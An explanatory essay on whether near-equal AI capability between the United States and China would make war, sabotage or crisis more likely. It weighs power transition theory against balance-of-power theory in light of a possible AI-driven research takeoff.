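# Would near-equal AI power make war between the United States and China more likely?

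## The question and the terms it needs

International-relations scholars have disagreed for decades about whether great powers are more likely to fight when they are about equally strong. One school considers equal strength the most dangerous situation, because each side can hope to win a war and neither feels it has to give way. Another considers it the safest, because neither side can count on winning and so neither dares to push the other very far. The debate was originally about strength in armies, factories and populations. It matters again because the United States and China are both approaching artificial intelligence (AI) that can do AI research by itself, and they may reach it only months apart.

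Scholars use "parity" to mean rough equality of power between two states. Exact equality is rare, so writers who study the rise and fall of great powers often say parity begins when the rising state has about 80% of the leader's power. The opposite is preponderance, in which one state is clearly more powerful than any rival.

Each school has identified a real effect. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, considered two states bargaining over territory as one of them grows stronger. The weaker state now has worse prospects in a war, so it is more willing to accept any given demand, which makes war less likely. But the stronger state knows this and demands more, and larger demands are more likely to meet resistance. Writers who think preponderance keeps the peace stress the weaker side's willingness to give in, while those who think parity does so stress that equality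 restrains everyone's demands. Logic alone does not show which effect is larger, and statistics have not settled it. Powell listed studies with contradictory results, and almost thirty years later *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still reported no consensus.

### AI that improves AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must match or exceed the most competent people at these tasks. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that many leaders of AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power, in which case superintelligence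 could arrive within three to five years. Some researchers are more sceptical.

The rivalry between states may depend on an earlier development, AI good enough to replace AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring a larger and faster research staff. These systems then build better AI systems, which are better researchers still. Software makes the loop quick because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions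 of top human researchers. AI systems already do some of this work. At Anthropic, a leading American developer, they did 26% of the research and development work by themselves in August 2026, with only broad human oversight, up from 1% in March.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on diminishing returns, since researchers find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, for the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, good ideas become scarce faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Estimates based on past progress in three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now within about a year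 and a half.

Several things might slow or prevent an explosion. Training a large model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. If useful experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, which is fair, since the estimates of *r* come from a period when people did nearly all the research. They also judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though the newest systems are probably close to it.

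A parallel takeoff is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress in two countries at about the same time. A near-tie is a situation in which one AI power leads another by months, so either might reach a given capability first.

In an ordinary commercial race, a lead of that size is worth some market share. A phone maker that is eight months behind sells a slightly worse phone and catches up within a model or two. The same lead matters more during a takeoff because progress is faster. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, eight months would bring as much of it as eighty months do now, or more than six years' worth. A country could therefore stay eight months behind on the calendar and still fall years behind in what its systems can do.

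Some writers think that such a gap could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that the holder of very advanced AI might well dominate a rival that had only today's AI, yet fail to dominate one whose AI was slightly behind. They add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Both sides accept that a big enough gap could be decisive, but they disagree about how big a gap a few months would open, which depends on *r* and the bottlenecks.

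A company that falls behind can cut its prices or sell itself, but a nuclear-armed government that expects a rival to dominate it can also turn to military threats or force. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a modest military lead becoming decisive could prompt rivals to take or threaten action first.

### Three meanings of parity

When journalists write that the United States and China are near parity in AI, they are usually thinking of test scores. This is parity of AI capability, meaning that the two countries' best systems perform about equally well. Older studies of war examined a broader parity of national power, which includes the economy, the armed forces, population and often allies. A government looking ahead may care most about parity of prospects, where each side has about the same chance of leading a year from now.

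Two countries can be equal in one of these senses and unequal in the others. Suppose countries A and B release equally good models in the same week. A's economy is twice the size of B's and its navy is much stronger, but B has five times A's computing power. They are equal in AI capability, and A is well ahead in national power, but B is more likely to lead in AI next year because it can run five times as many automated researchers. The five-to-one ratio is realistic, since the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Segal.

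A government may not be able to use its country's AI capability. Private companies build the leading American models, and Segal describes how one of them, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. China has a policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces. The two governments could therefore differ in what they can do with AI, even if their countries' models are equally capable.

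Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, observe that scholars who compare balance with preponderance almost always mean relative military strength. In their own model, each state has a share of military power, which sets its chance of winning a war, and a share of political power, which sets what it receives in peace. In the simplest version, the probability of war equals the difference between one state's two shares. If two states each have half the military power, they are at parity by the usual measure, but if one receives only 30% of the benefits of peace, the probability of war is 20%. If one state instead has 70% of both the military power and the benefits, neither side has a reason to attack, despite the military imbalance. These percentages rest on the artificial assumption that a war is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to the entire prize. The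 link between mismatched shares and war depends less on this assumption. AI could create such a mismatch quickly if it changed a state's military power long before treaties, borders and trade rules caught up.

### The level of power and its expected change

Parity describes the balance of power on a given day, not which way it is moving. Two states are at parity if each has held half the power for a generation and expects to go on doing so. They are also at parity if each holds half the power today, but one held 30% ten years ago and expects to hold 70% ten years from now. In the second case, the declining state has a reason to worry that neither state has in the first.

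Powell's 1996 model assumed a fixed distribution of power, which he named as one of its main limitations. In real cases, the effects of equal power are often hard to separate from the effects of changing power. Great powers often become equal because one is catching up, and the challenger may go on to overtake the dominant state, meaning that it passes that state in overall power. If war breaks out, the cause may be equality, the approach of overtaking, or the declining state's fear of what would happen after it was overtaken.

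Governments also act on forecasts, which can be wrong and can change much faster than power does. Economic growth shifts the balance over decades, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly. A government might therefore go from expecting a draw to expecting defeat within weeks, because of a single intelligence report about a rival's laboratory, while every published measure still showed the two countries level. Fear of future defeat is the usual motive for a preventive attack, which uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that a government believes is about to come.

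### War, sabotage and crisis

The claim that parity makes conflict more likely is hard to assess without specifying the kind of conflict. War means sustained fighting between the armed forces of two states. Sabotage means covert or limited damage to a rival's AI programme, such as a cyberattack that ruins a training run. A crisis is a confrontation in which both governments think war could follow soon, though most crises end without war. A missile strike on a data centre is hard to classify as either sabotage or war, because the attacker might intend a single limited blow and the target country might regard it as the start of a war.

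Rendall and colleagues consider cyberattacks an obvious thing to try, but find it unclear whether they would stop a determined programme. They find it hard to imagine a government starting an open war to halt a nuclear-armed rival's research while that research looks harmless. They can more easily imagine a crisis in which a government is ready to risk nuclear war, as the United States was over Cuba in 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute. They think an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis there becoming a war.

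These risks need not rise and fall together. If both governments are afraid of war, sabotage may look like a safer way to slow the other side down, so a near-tie could lead to more sabotage without making war more likely. Sabotage can also worsen a crisis. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Both sides may then expect to win.

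### The positions and what divides them

In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that the gap could reach nine months. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), compares performance instead of time and puts the difference at around 3%, the lowest on record. By either measure, this is a near-tie in AI capability, though it may not be parity in the word's other two senses.

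Theorists disagree about how near-equal power affects the risk of war. According to power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski began in 1958, major war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the dominant one. Balance-of-power theorists argue instead that equal power deters attack and one side's superiority invites it. Others think the expected change in the balance of power matters more than the current balance.

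Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether a lead in AI becomes national power, and how fast. If it does so slowly or hardly at all, a tie between models has little bearing on war. The second is whether rivals can tell who is ahead, since equality will not reliably deter either side if neither can see it. The third is whether nuclear weapons still deter. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, complained that researchers had mixed balances of power with "balances of terror". A country that can destroy its rival in retaliation may be safe even when it is much weaker. The fourth is who would have reason to attack, and when. It could be the leader while its lead lasts, the follower before the lead becomes decisive, or neither.

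## The view that near-equality is dangerous

When A. F. K. Organski published *World Politics* in 1958, most writers believed that governments kept the peace by shifting alliances until the two sides were about equal. Organski, an American political scientist, thought the biggest shifts in power came instead from changes inside countries, as they industrialised and their governments learned to tax and organise large populations. Unlike changes in alliances, these took decades, and rivals could do little to stop them. Countries also went through them at different times, so a state could lead the world for two generations before a much larger one began catching up. Organski's account of why that moment is dangerous is known as power transition theory.

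### How a late start can lead to war

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers just below it, and many weaker countries underneath. A University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions*, a 2000 restatement of the theory, describes the great powers as potential rivals of the dominant state that also help it run the system. Most of them cooperate because the rules suit them, and the dominant state and its friends wrote those rules. As Degterev, Ramich and Tsvyk (2021) point out in *U.S.-China*, the United States and its allies designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, so they naturally dominate both.

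When a country with a very large population industrialises, it grows stronger but has only a small share of the benefits, because the older powers divided them without giving it a say. While it is weak it accepts this, because it would lose a war. As it draws level it asks for more. The dominant state could give way, but it fears that the challenger will go on to rewrite the rules that keep the dominant state rich and safe. By now each side has a reasonable chance of winning and something worth fighting over. The danger passes once the challenger is far ahead, because the old leader can no longer resist.

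In this theory, war requires both parity and dissatisfaction. The United States overtook Britain without a war, which Organski thought was because Americans were broadly content with the order Britain had built. A small country may hate the existing order for decades but be too weak to challenge it. Organski also thought war was more likely if the challenger rose quickly, if the leading country refused to adapt, if the two had no tradition of friendship, or if the challenger wanted to set up a competing order.

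Even then, Organski expected only a higher risk of war. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that he foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. Degterev and colleagues complain that Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who popularised the theory as the "Thucydides Trap", turned a claim about probabilities into one about destiny. This is a little unfair, since Allison asks in his book's subtitle whether the two countries can escape.

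### What the 80% convention measures

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler treated two states as roughly equal once the challenger had about 80% of the leader's power. Degterev and colleagues put the end of the transition at 120%. Later work in the same tradition places the greatest danger at a ratio of 4:5 or 5:6, shortly before the challenger overtakes the leader. Researchers need some cut-off to sort their cases, but nothing special happens at exactly 80%. National power is hard to measure, and a state that measures a fifth weaker may still have a fair chance in a war.

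Whether China has reached the 80% cut-off depends on the measure. Degterev and colleagues use gross domestic product (GDP) at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. On that measure, China reached 81% of the American level by 2010 and passed the United States in 2014, so the dangerous period would have begun about sixteen years ago. At market exchange rates, China's economy is still well below 80% of America's, so the period would not have begun yet.

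Near-equality is even harder to judge in AI, because the result depends on the measure. China Daily reports that the best Chinese models perform within 3% of the best American ones, which would put China well past the 80% line. Measured by computing power, China would be far below it, with about a fifth of the American total in 2025. Organski and Kugler also chose their cut-off for whole economies, and there is no particular reason to think it applies to test scores.

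Degterev and colleagues also apply the 80% threshold to the American trade war with Japan, which they date to 1985, when Japanese income per person reached 80% of the American level. They say a forced rise in the yen and pressure on Japan's chip industry helped cause decades of slow growth. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the theory concerns a country's total power and Japan's total output never came that close to America's. It does show that a leading country worried about a fast-growing rival can turn to economic pressure first.

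### Who strikes, and when

Writers in this tradition agree that catching up is dangerous, but they disagree about who would start the war. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up, because it would be impatient to rise faster. But a country that expects to be stronger than its rival in ten years has good reason to wait. In 1980, after looking at past wars, Organski and Kugler concluded instead that the fighting came after the challenger had overtaken the old leader, when it was strong enough to demand a new order and the old leader still would not grant it.

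Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), thought the dominant state might strike first. It pays for armed forces and allies all over the world, its citizens get used to consuming more, and its best technologies spread to other countries, which can copy them for less than it spent developing them. Over time its share of the world's power falls, but it still runs the international system. Gilpin called this mismatch disequilibrium and thought great powers had usually resolved it through hegemonic war, a war that decides which state will govern the system. Before that happens, the dominant state can try to raise more money at home or cut its commitments abroad. It can also launch a preventive attack while it still has the military advantage, which is attractive because it would remove the source of the problem.

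Gilpin's version gives the attacker a clearer motive than Organski's does, since waiting hurts the leader and helps the challenger. But it makes equality less important, because a leader with twice its rival's power would have the same motive if it expected to lose that advantage.

A preventive war may also achieve less than the leader hopes. Organski and Kugler found that even a country in ruins can recover almost completely in about 20 years, which they called the phoenix factor. In the industrial age this was a strong argument against preventive war, because the winner would face the same rival again a generation later. That argument may be weaker in a takeoff. If a few months' lead at the right moment equals years of ordinary progress, an attack that delays a rival by one year could matter a great deal, even if the rival recovers completely.

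Some American analysts already want their government to think about such choices. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out how it could halt a Chinese AGI programme and at what point it would want to intervene. It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China develops AGI first. The exercise would not be a plan to intervene, and intervention need not mean war. But the recommendation would have the leading state consider whether to act against a rising one, as Gilpin expected.

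### AI and the sources of power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint posted on the American Political Science Association's server in August 2026, makes the case for extending Organski's theory from steel, railways and tax offices to AI. It argues that scholars tend to treat AI as a single capability or as a matter for one sector. Power transition theorists derive a state's power from its demographic, economic and political capacity, and AI could change all three. The argument is conceptual, so it leaves open how large these changes would be and which country would gain.

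In its simplest form, the theory's measure of power is a multiplication:

power = population × output per person × political capacity

Political capacity means the government's ability to collect resources and use them for its own goals. Because population, output per person and political capacity are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the state's power. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so with equal political capacity it would match American power once its output per person reached a quarter of the American level.

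Some Americans think the United States would lose out to China if the two countries had equally good technology. Weinberg argues in *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China* that the country with the larger population would then win. Rogoff (2018) takes nearly the opposite view, that AI could turn China's huge labour force into a handicap.

Both may be right at different stages of automation. Suppose the United States has one unit of workers and China has four, all equally productive. AI systems then begin to do human work, and each country has them in proportion to its share of the world's AI computing power, which in 2025 was roughly 75% for the United States and 15% for China. If the world's AI systems do one unit of work, the United States has a total of 1.75 units and China has 4.15. At five units of AI work, each country has 4.75. At ten, the United States has 8.5 and China has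 5.5, or about 65% of the American total. As AI becomes a larger part of the workforce, computing power comes to matter more than population. Real economies are not this simple, and China's share of computing power could rise. But the example shows that AI could first bring the two countries closer together and then push them apart, or the other way round.

The effects on political capacity are harder to judge. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. That would make a government such as China's more secure at home, but not necessarily better at raising taxes or running an army, which are closer to the theory's original sense of political capacity. AI might also weaken American political capacity, for example if job losses set voters against each other. CNAS includes such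 political effects among the ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries, and wants programmes to cushion them.

A bigger difficulty is that AI might make population and output per person poor guides to which country is ahead. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, criticises the common assumption that AI will simply make each country's existing aircraft and businesses somewhat faster and stronger. It argues that AI is likely, over the longer term, to change how nations create power.

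### Would parallel takeoffs be a power transition?

In an ordinary power transition, the challenger grows faster than the leader. The AI race does not fit this pattern well, because the United States is both the dominant state and the leader in AI. If AI raises growth most in the country with the best models, America would pull away and the transition would stop or reverse. Power transition theorists would expect this to make war less likely once the gap was wide. China might act before then out of fear of being left behind, but that differs from Organski's theory, in which the challenger fights because it is growing stronger.

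If both countries grew at the same rate in a parallel takeoff, there would be no power transition. Even at 30% a year, the ratio between their economies would stay the same. If they started out equal, this would still be worrying on Organski's theory, because parity would last as long as their growth rates matched, and a dissatisfied challenger would have a fair chance of winning throughout that time.

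Overtaking would require China to turn AI into growth faster than the United States does. Some Chinese commentators expect this. Gao Zhikai, a vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026) that electricity is now the main constraint on AI and that China generates 2.5 times as much as the United States. Gao also expects China to become self-sufficient in chips within a few years. That forecast is optimistic, but a country with more electricity and more factories could plausibly build robots and data centres faster, even if its models were slightly worse.

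In that case the transition could be very quick. If China's economy grew by 5% a year and America's by 2%, China would take about fourteen years to go from 80% of American output to 120%. If AI raised those rates to 30% and 20%, the same change would take about five years.

A shorter transition means fewer years when both sides might hope to win. But Organski thought a fast rise made war more likely, partly because the leader had no time to get used to the change. In fourteen years the United States would hold at least three presidential elections. Governments could also renegotiate voting shares in international institutions several times in that period, but in five years they might not finish one negotiation. The theory does not establish whether a short but more dangerous transition carries a higher total risk than a long one. Past cases offer little guidance, since no large economy has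 grown by 30% a year.

AI also weakens Organski's assumption that outsiders can do little about a rival's growth. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts which ones China can buy. The leader can therefore slow the challenger without attacking it, which should make a preventive attack less tempting. But the restrictions give the challenger a new complaint about the rules.

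### The case for a clear American lead

If parity is dangerous, the obvious policy is to avoid it. Joshua Goldstein draws this conclusion from Organski's work and calls it conservative, in a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*. On this view, protecting the existing order keeps the peace, so the United States should resist any erosion of its predominance.

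Several people in the AI industry have reached a similar view by a different route. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needed a healthy lead over China. In a close race, he wrote, neither side could risk slowing down to make its systems safe, whereas a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in the same year. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and would use that advantage to achieve military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until the holdouts saw that they would do better to join.

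Amodei's later statements are more cautious about how democracies should use such a lead. Semafor reported in January 2026 that his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* supported controls on chip exports to China and still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. According to The Decoder, the essay also favours using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. Amodei was less sure about autonomous weapons and worried that too few people would have a "finger on the button".

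Anthropic itself has taken a firmer position. On 14 May 2026, while Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were meeting in Beijing, it published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. Backer (2026) quotes the paper's central claim, that it is "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic's reasons have more to do with repression and with managing the arrival of powerful AI than with the balance of power. A Chinese lead might be bad for those reasons without causing war, so the paper only partly supports the idea that an American lead keeps the peace. Anthropic sells AI to the American government and competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the policy it recommends.

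Critics object that trying to gain a clear lead could provoke the war it is meant to prevent, an argument Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop in *The Manhattan Trap*. The objection is strong, and it follows from power transition theory itself. Organski thought the world was peaceful when one state was already far ahead, but he did not show that a state could safely get there from a near-tie. While the United States was turning a lead of months into one of years, there would be a period when China could see what was happening and could still respond.

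The policy could also make China less satisfied with the existing order, which is the other condition for war. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, traces China's approach to technology partly to science's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression. Leaders who see technology this way are unlikely to regard chip controls as an ordinary trade dispute. An American rush for superiority could also make AGI the guiding aim of China's AI community. CNAS finds that it already is in Silicon Valley but is not yet in China, and might never be.

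Supporters of a clear lead can reply that China will pursue advanced AI whatever the United States does, and that a near-tie is dangerous too. This is plausible, and AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But it supports keeping an existing lead more than trying to make that lead decisive.

Belief in the theory may itself be a risk. Gao told 凤凰网 that Allison's book has persuaded much of the American government that war is coming, and that people who believe this will conclude it is better to fight early than late. Gao offers no evidence that American officials reason this way. Degterev and colleagues, who find the theory largely convincing, also worry that its influence on decision-makers could make it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

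### Is China dissatisfied?

Parity would matter much less if China were content with the present order. Researchers cannot observe contentment directly, so they look at whether a state has the same allies as the leading state and whether it is arming unusually fast. China shares no treaty ally with the United States, and its nuclear arsenal is growing quickly. But a frightened state would also arm itself, so an arms build-up does not show whether a government wants to change the rules or expects an attack.

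China's record in international institutions is mixed. It joined the IMF and the World Bank in 1980 and the World Trade Organization in 2001, after 15 years of negotiations. Degterev and colleagues say that China first accepted international rules, then began changing them, and more recently began making them. Their main example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, based in Beijing, in which China had 26.6% of the votes. But five of the seven rich democracies in the G7 had joined the bank, so it is hardly the competing order that Organski had in mind.

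China's clearest dissatisfaction is over territory. It claims Taiwan and much of the South China Sea, and WOKV's *The Latest* (2026) reported that Xi issued a warning about Taiwan at the May summit. A government may be happy with the trading system and still be willing to fight over an island. Power transition theorists usually speak of dissatisfaction with the international order as a whole, so their theory is hard to apply to a country that accepts most of the rules but completely rejects one or two.

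Xi has addressed the theory directly several times this year, always in Allison's terms. The phrase "Thucydides Trap" comes from the ancient Greek historian's remark that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, led to war between them. In May, Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome the trap, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a speech at the White House on 24 September, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). He also said that competition should be a race in which the countries catch up with each other, not a wrestling match that one of them must lose.

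Xi returned to the trap on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the Chinese, American and Russian leaders, and said it was "by no means a destiny", according to People's Daily's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The fuller Chinese wording in 凤凰网 adds that the outcome depends on the major countries' choices. James Lee makes a similar point in *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum* (2026), from IGCC, a University of California research institute. Lee argues that modern theorists put too much weight on shifts in power and that Thucydides also blamed the choices of particular leaders, including Pericles.

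These remarks are weak evidence that China is satisfied with the present order. A rising state that expects time to favour it has good reason to say that war is avoidable, whether or not it likes that order, because it wants its rival to stay calm while it grows. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thinks that much of China's rise has already happened and that the harder question is whether the two countries can accommodate each other's ambitions. Xi has not suggested in his speeches that China will give up any of its ambitions.

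Xi's requests in Shenzhen are more informative than the phrase about destiny. Xi told the other leaders to respect one another's core interests, which for China include Taiwan, and not to challenge one another's red lines. Xi also called on all three countries to safeguard the postwar international order. Chinese leaders say that Taiwan's return to China is part of that order, so a call to safeguard it can include a demand to change who governs Taiwan, even though it sounds like the language of a satisfied power.

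Rauch, in an article for the US Air Force's Air University, distinguishes being dissatisfied with the status quo from being willing to commit to changing it, a distinction that power transition theorists tend to blur. China at present may fit the description of a dissatisfied state that is unwilling to make that commitment fairly well. Lee reports that purges dominated the Communist Party's meeting in October, and that more than half of the senior officials targeted came from the upper ranks of the armed forces. Analysts took this as a sign that Xi lacks confidence in the military and that a war over Taiwan is less likely in the near term. But both countries' armed forces still plan around 2027 as the year by which China might be able to invade Taiwan.

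Rauch also argues that the dominant state's attitude can vary as much as the challenger's. Power transition theorists normally assume that the leader is satisfied because it wrote the rules. Degterev and colleagues think the first Trump administration abandoned the liberal order on which American leadership had rested. If the United States also wants to change the rules, the theory no longer has a clear defender of the status quo, and some of China's complaints might become easier to settle. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) mentions concern among some observers of the Shenzhen summit that the three leaders might divide the world into spheres of influence. Such a bargain could make China more satisfied at the expense of its neighbours.

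He, Wivel and colleagues, who include T. V. Paul, a leading scholar of peaceful change, are more optimistic in *Understanding change in times of crises* (2026). They regard America's relative decline as inevitable but think a major war between the two countries is unlikely. They cite nuclear weapons, military technology that currently favours the defender, the increased influence of smaller countries, and governments' growing tendency to compete through trade and institutions. They think China is defending many existing institutions while trying, with only partial success, to build new ones. They would count it as a real change in the international order if China took over the IMF and began lending without conditions. They do not rule out limited wars, or even large ones, including over Taiwan.

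Cai (2025), in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, argues that AI sharpens the competition for power but also ties the two countries together through shared supply chains, common risks and scientists who work across borders. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition". Supply chains are now a weaker restraint than they were, because both governments are trying to depend less on each other for chips.

He and colleagues say their forecast could prove wrong if only one great power or coalition gained a foolproof offensive capability. They think this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so quickly. The small gap between American and Chinese models supports this view. But Aschenbrenner and others expect self-improving AI to make a lead of months much more valuable than it has been so far. If they are right, a technology could spread within a year and still arrive too late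 to protect the country that was behind.

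## The view that near-equality deters

Balance-of-power theory implies that two countries with equally good AI should be less likely to fight than if one were far ahead. Its proponents would therefore see the clear American lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have argued for as a danger in itself. The best-known modern versions of the theory come from the American political scientists Hans Morgenthau, Inis Claude and Kenneth Waltz.

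### Why a stronger neighbour is a threat

The argument starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above states. A small company can sue a large one that cheats it, but a country that loses territory to a larger neighbour can only complain to the United Nations. The UN has no army of its own, so the country must defend itself or find allies to defend it.

A stronger state can exploit this, often without a war. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, gives two American examples. The United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week, and it undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, without openly using force. Waltz adds that weaker states have reason to worry even about a well-behaved great power, because they cannot know how it will behave later.

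Equal strength makes exploitation harder because an attacker would suffer losses even in victory and could no longer count on winning. Suppose two countries each hold half of something worth 100. If they fight, each loses 20 and the winner takes everything. With an even chance of winning, a country can expect 30 from war, which is half of 100 minus the 20 it loses by fighting. It already has 50, so it stays at peace. If its chance of winning rises to 80%, it can expect 60 and has a reason to attack. But a country that held only 20, like Organski's dissatisfied challenger, would have a reason to attack even with a 50% chance of winning, because it could expect 30.

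Morgenthau thought people wanted power partly for its own sake, so states would always compete for it. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argued that fear alone could explain the competition. Even if every state wants only to be safe, one state's weapons worry its neighbours, who arm in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Waltz concluded that a sensible government wants enough power to discourage an attack but not so much that others combine against it.

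Claude (1963) supported the theory with more reservations. *Power and International Relations* compares the balance of power with world government and with collective security, under which all states promise to act together against any aggressor. Claude judged the balance of power the most realistic of the three, but thought it worked more reliably alongside the UN, which gave governments a way to settle disputes peacefully.

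Morgenthau argued that governments cannot measure power exactly, so a cautious one will want a margin of safety over its rival rather than equality. Two rivals cannot both have that margin, so a balance may result from each country trying to get ahead and failing.

### Two ways of restoring a balance

A state that falls behind can look for allies, which scholars call external balancing, or build up its own strength, which they call internal balancing. Waltz's historical examples are mostly of alliances. France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler, each looked strong enough to dominate Europe, and each time a coalition formed and defeated it. These coalitions restored the balance by fighting, so the theory gives more reason to think that balancing prevents conquest than that it prevents war.

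After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no coalition formed against the United States. Some scholars thought this was because other countries trusted it. Waltz thought it was because only one great power remained, whereas earlier great wars had left several. Europe had the money and the population but could not agree on a foreign policy, and Waltz expected the new balance to come from Asia. China's economy was growing by 7 to 9% a year, which doubles its size every eight to ten years. Waltz's forecast that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competent has held up well.

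China's rise was thus a case of internal balancing. Waltz thought it would end a dangerous imbalance, while Organski would have described it as the start of a dangerous transition.

*War is a choice, not a trap* (2022), published by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, applies Waltz's side of the argument to the present. It recommends that the United States stop trying to stay dominant in East Asia and accept a balance of power there, which America and its regional allies are strong enough to maintain. Its main historical lesson is that Athens brought disaster on itself by expanding its empire, which united other Greek cities against it.

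### Why two great powers may be steadier than several

Waltz thought a balance between two great powers was safer than one among five or six. When several powers are about equal, each depends heavily on its allies, and the most reckless ally can drag in the rest. In 1914 Germany felt it had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because it would otherwise have been alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could oppose them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain because it did not depend on either country for its own security.

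When there are only two great powers, each also knows which rival to watch. Before the Second World War, Neville Chamberlain could describe Czechoslovakia as a faraway country about which the British knew nothing. Harry Truman could not say that about Korea in 1950, because a gain for the Soviet side anywhere counted as a loss for America. Waltz admitted that two such rivals would tend to overreact to each other, but he thought miscalculation, the typical fault of a system with many great powers, was worse. Overreaction would at most waste money on weapons and perhaps cause limited wars, while miscalculation could let a threat grow until only a major war would stop it.

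The United States and China fit this description in AI, where no third country is close to them. But two of Waltz's reasons for optimism apply less well. He thought it helped that the United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other and could leave each other alone. The United States and China trade a great deal, and both have a stake in Taiwan's chip factories. Overreaction could also be more dangerous than Waltz supposed, because a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might do something much more harmful than buying too many missiles.

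Waltz credited much of the long peace of the Cold War to nuclear weapons, not just to there being only two great powers. Having two leading powers did not prevent war in ancient Greece, where Athens and Sparta each led one of the two main alliances and fought each other for most of 27 years.

### Different assumptions about the world

The two theories start from different assumptions about international politics, and they seem to give opposite answers about whether equality is safe.

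| | Balance-of-power theory | Power transition theory |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the system | Anarchy: no state can give the others orders | Hierarchy: a dominant state runs the system with its friends |
| Sources of power | Arms, resources and allies, which a government can add to on purpose | Population, productivity and political capacity, which grow slowly at home |
| What states want | Security, or power for its own sake | A larger share of the benefits and a say in the rules |
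| Whose power causes worry | Any state that is much stronger than the rest | A challenger that dislikes the existing order |
| View of time | The distribution of power at one moment | Growth and decline over decades |

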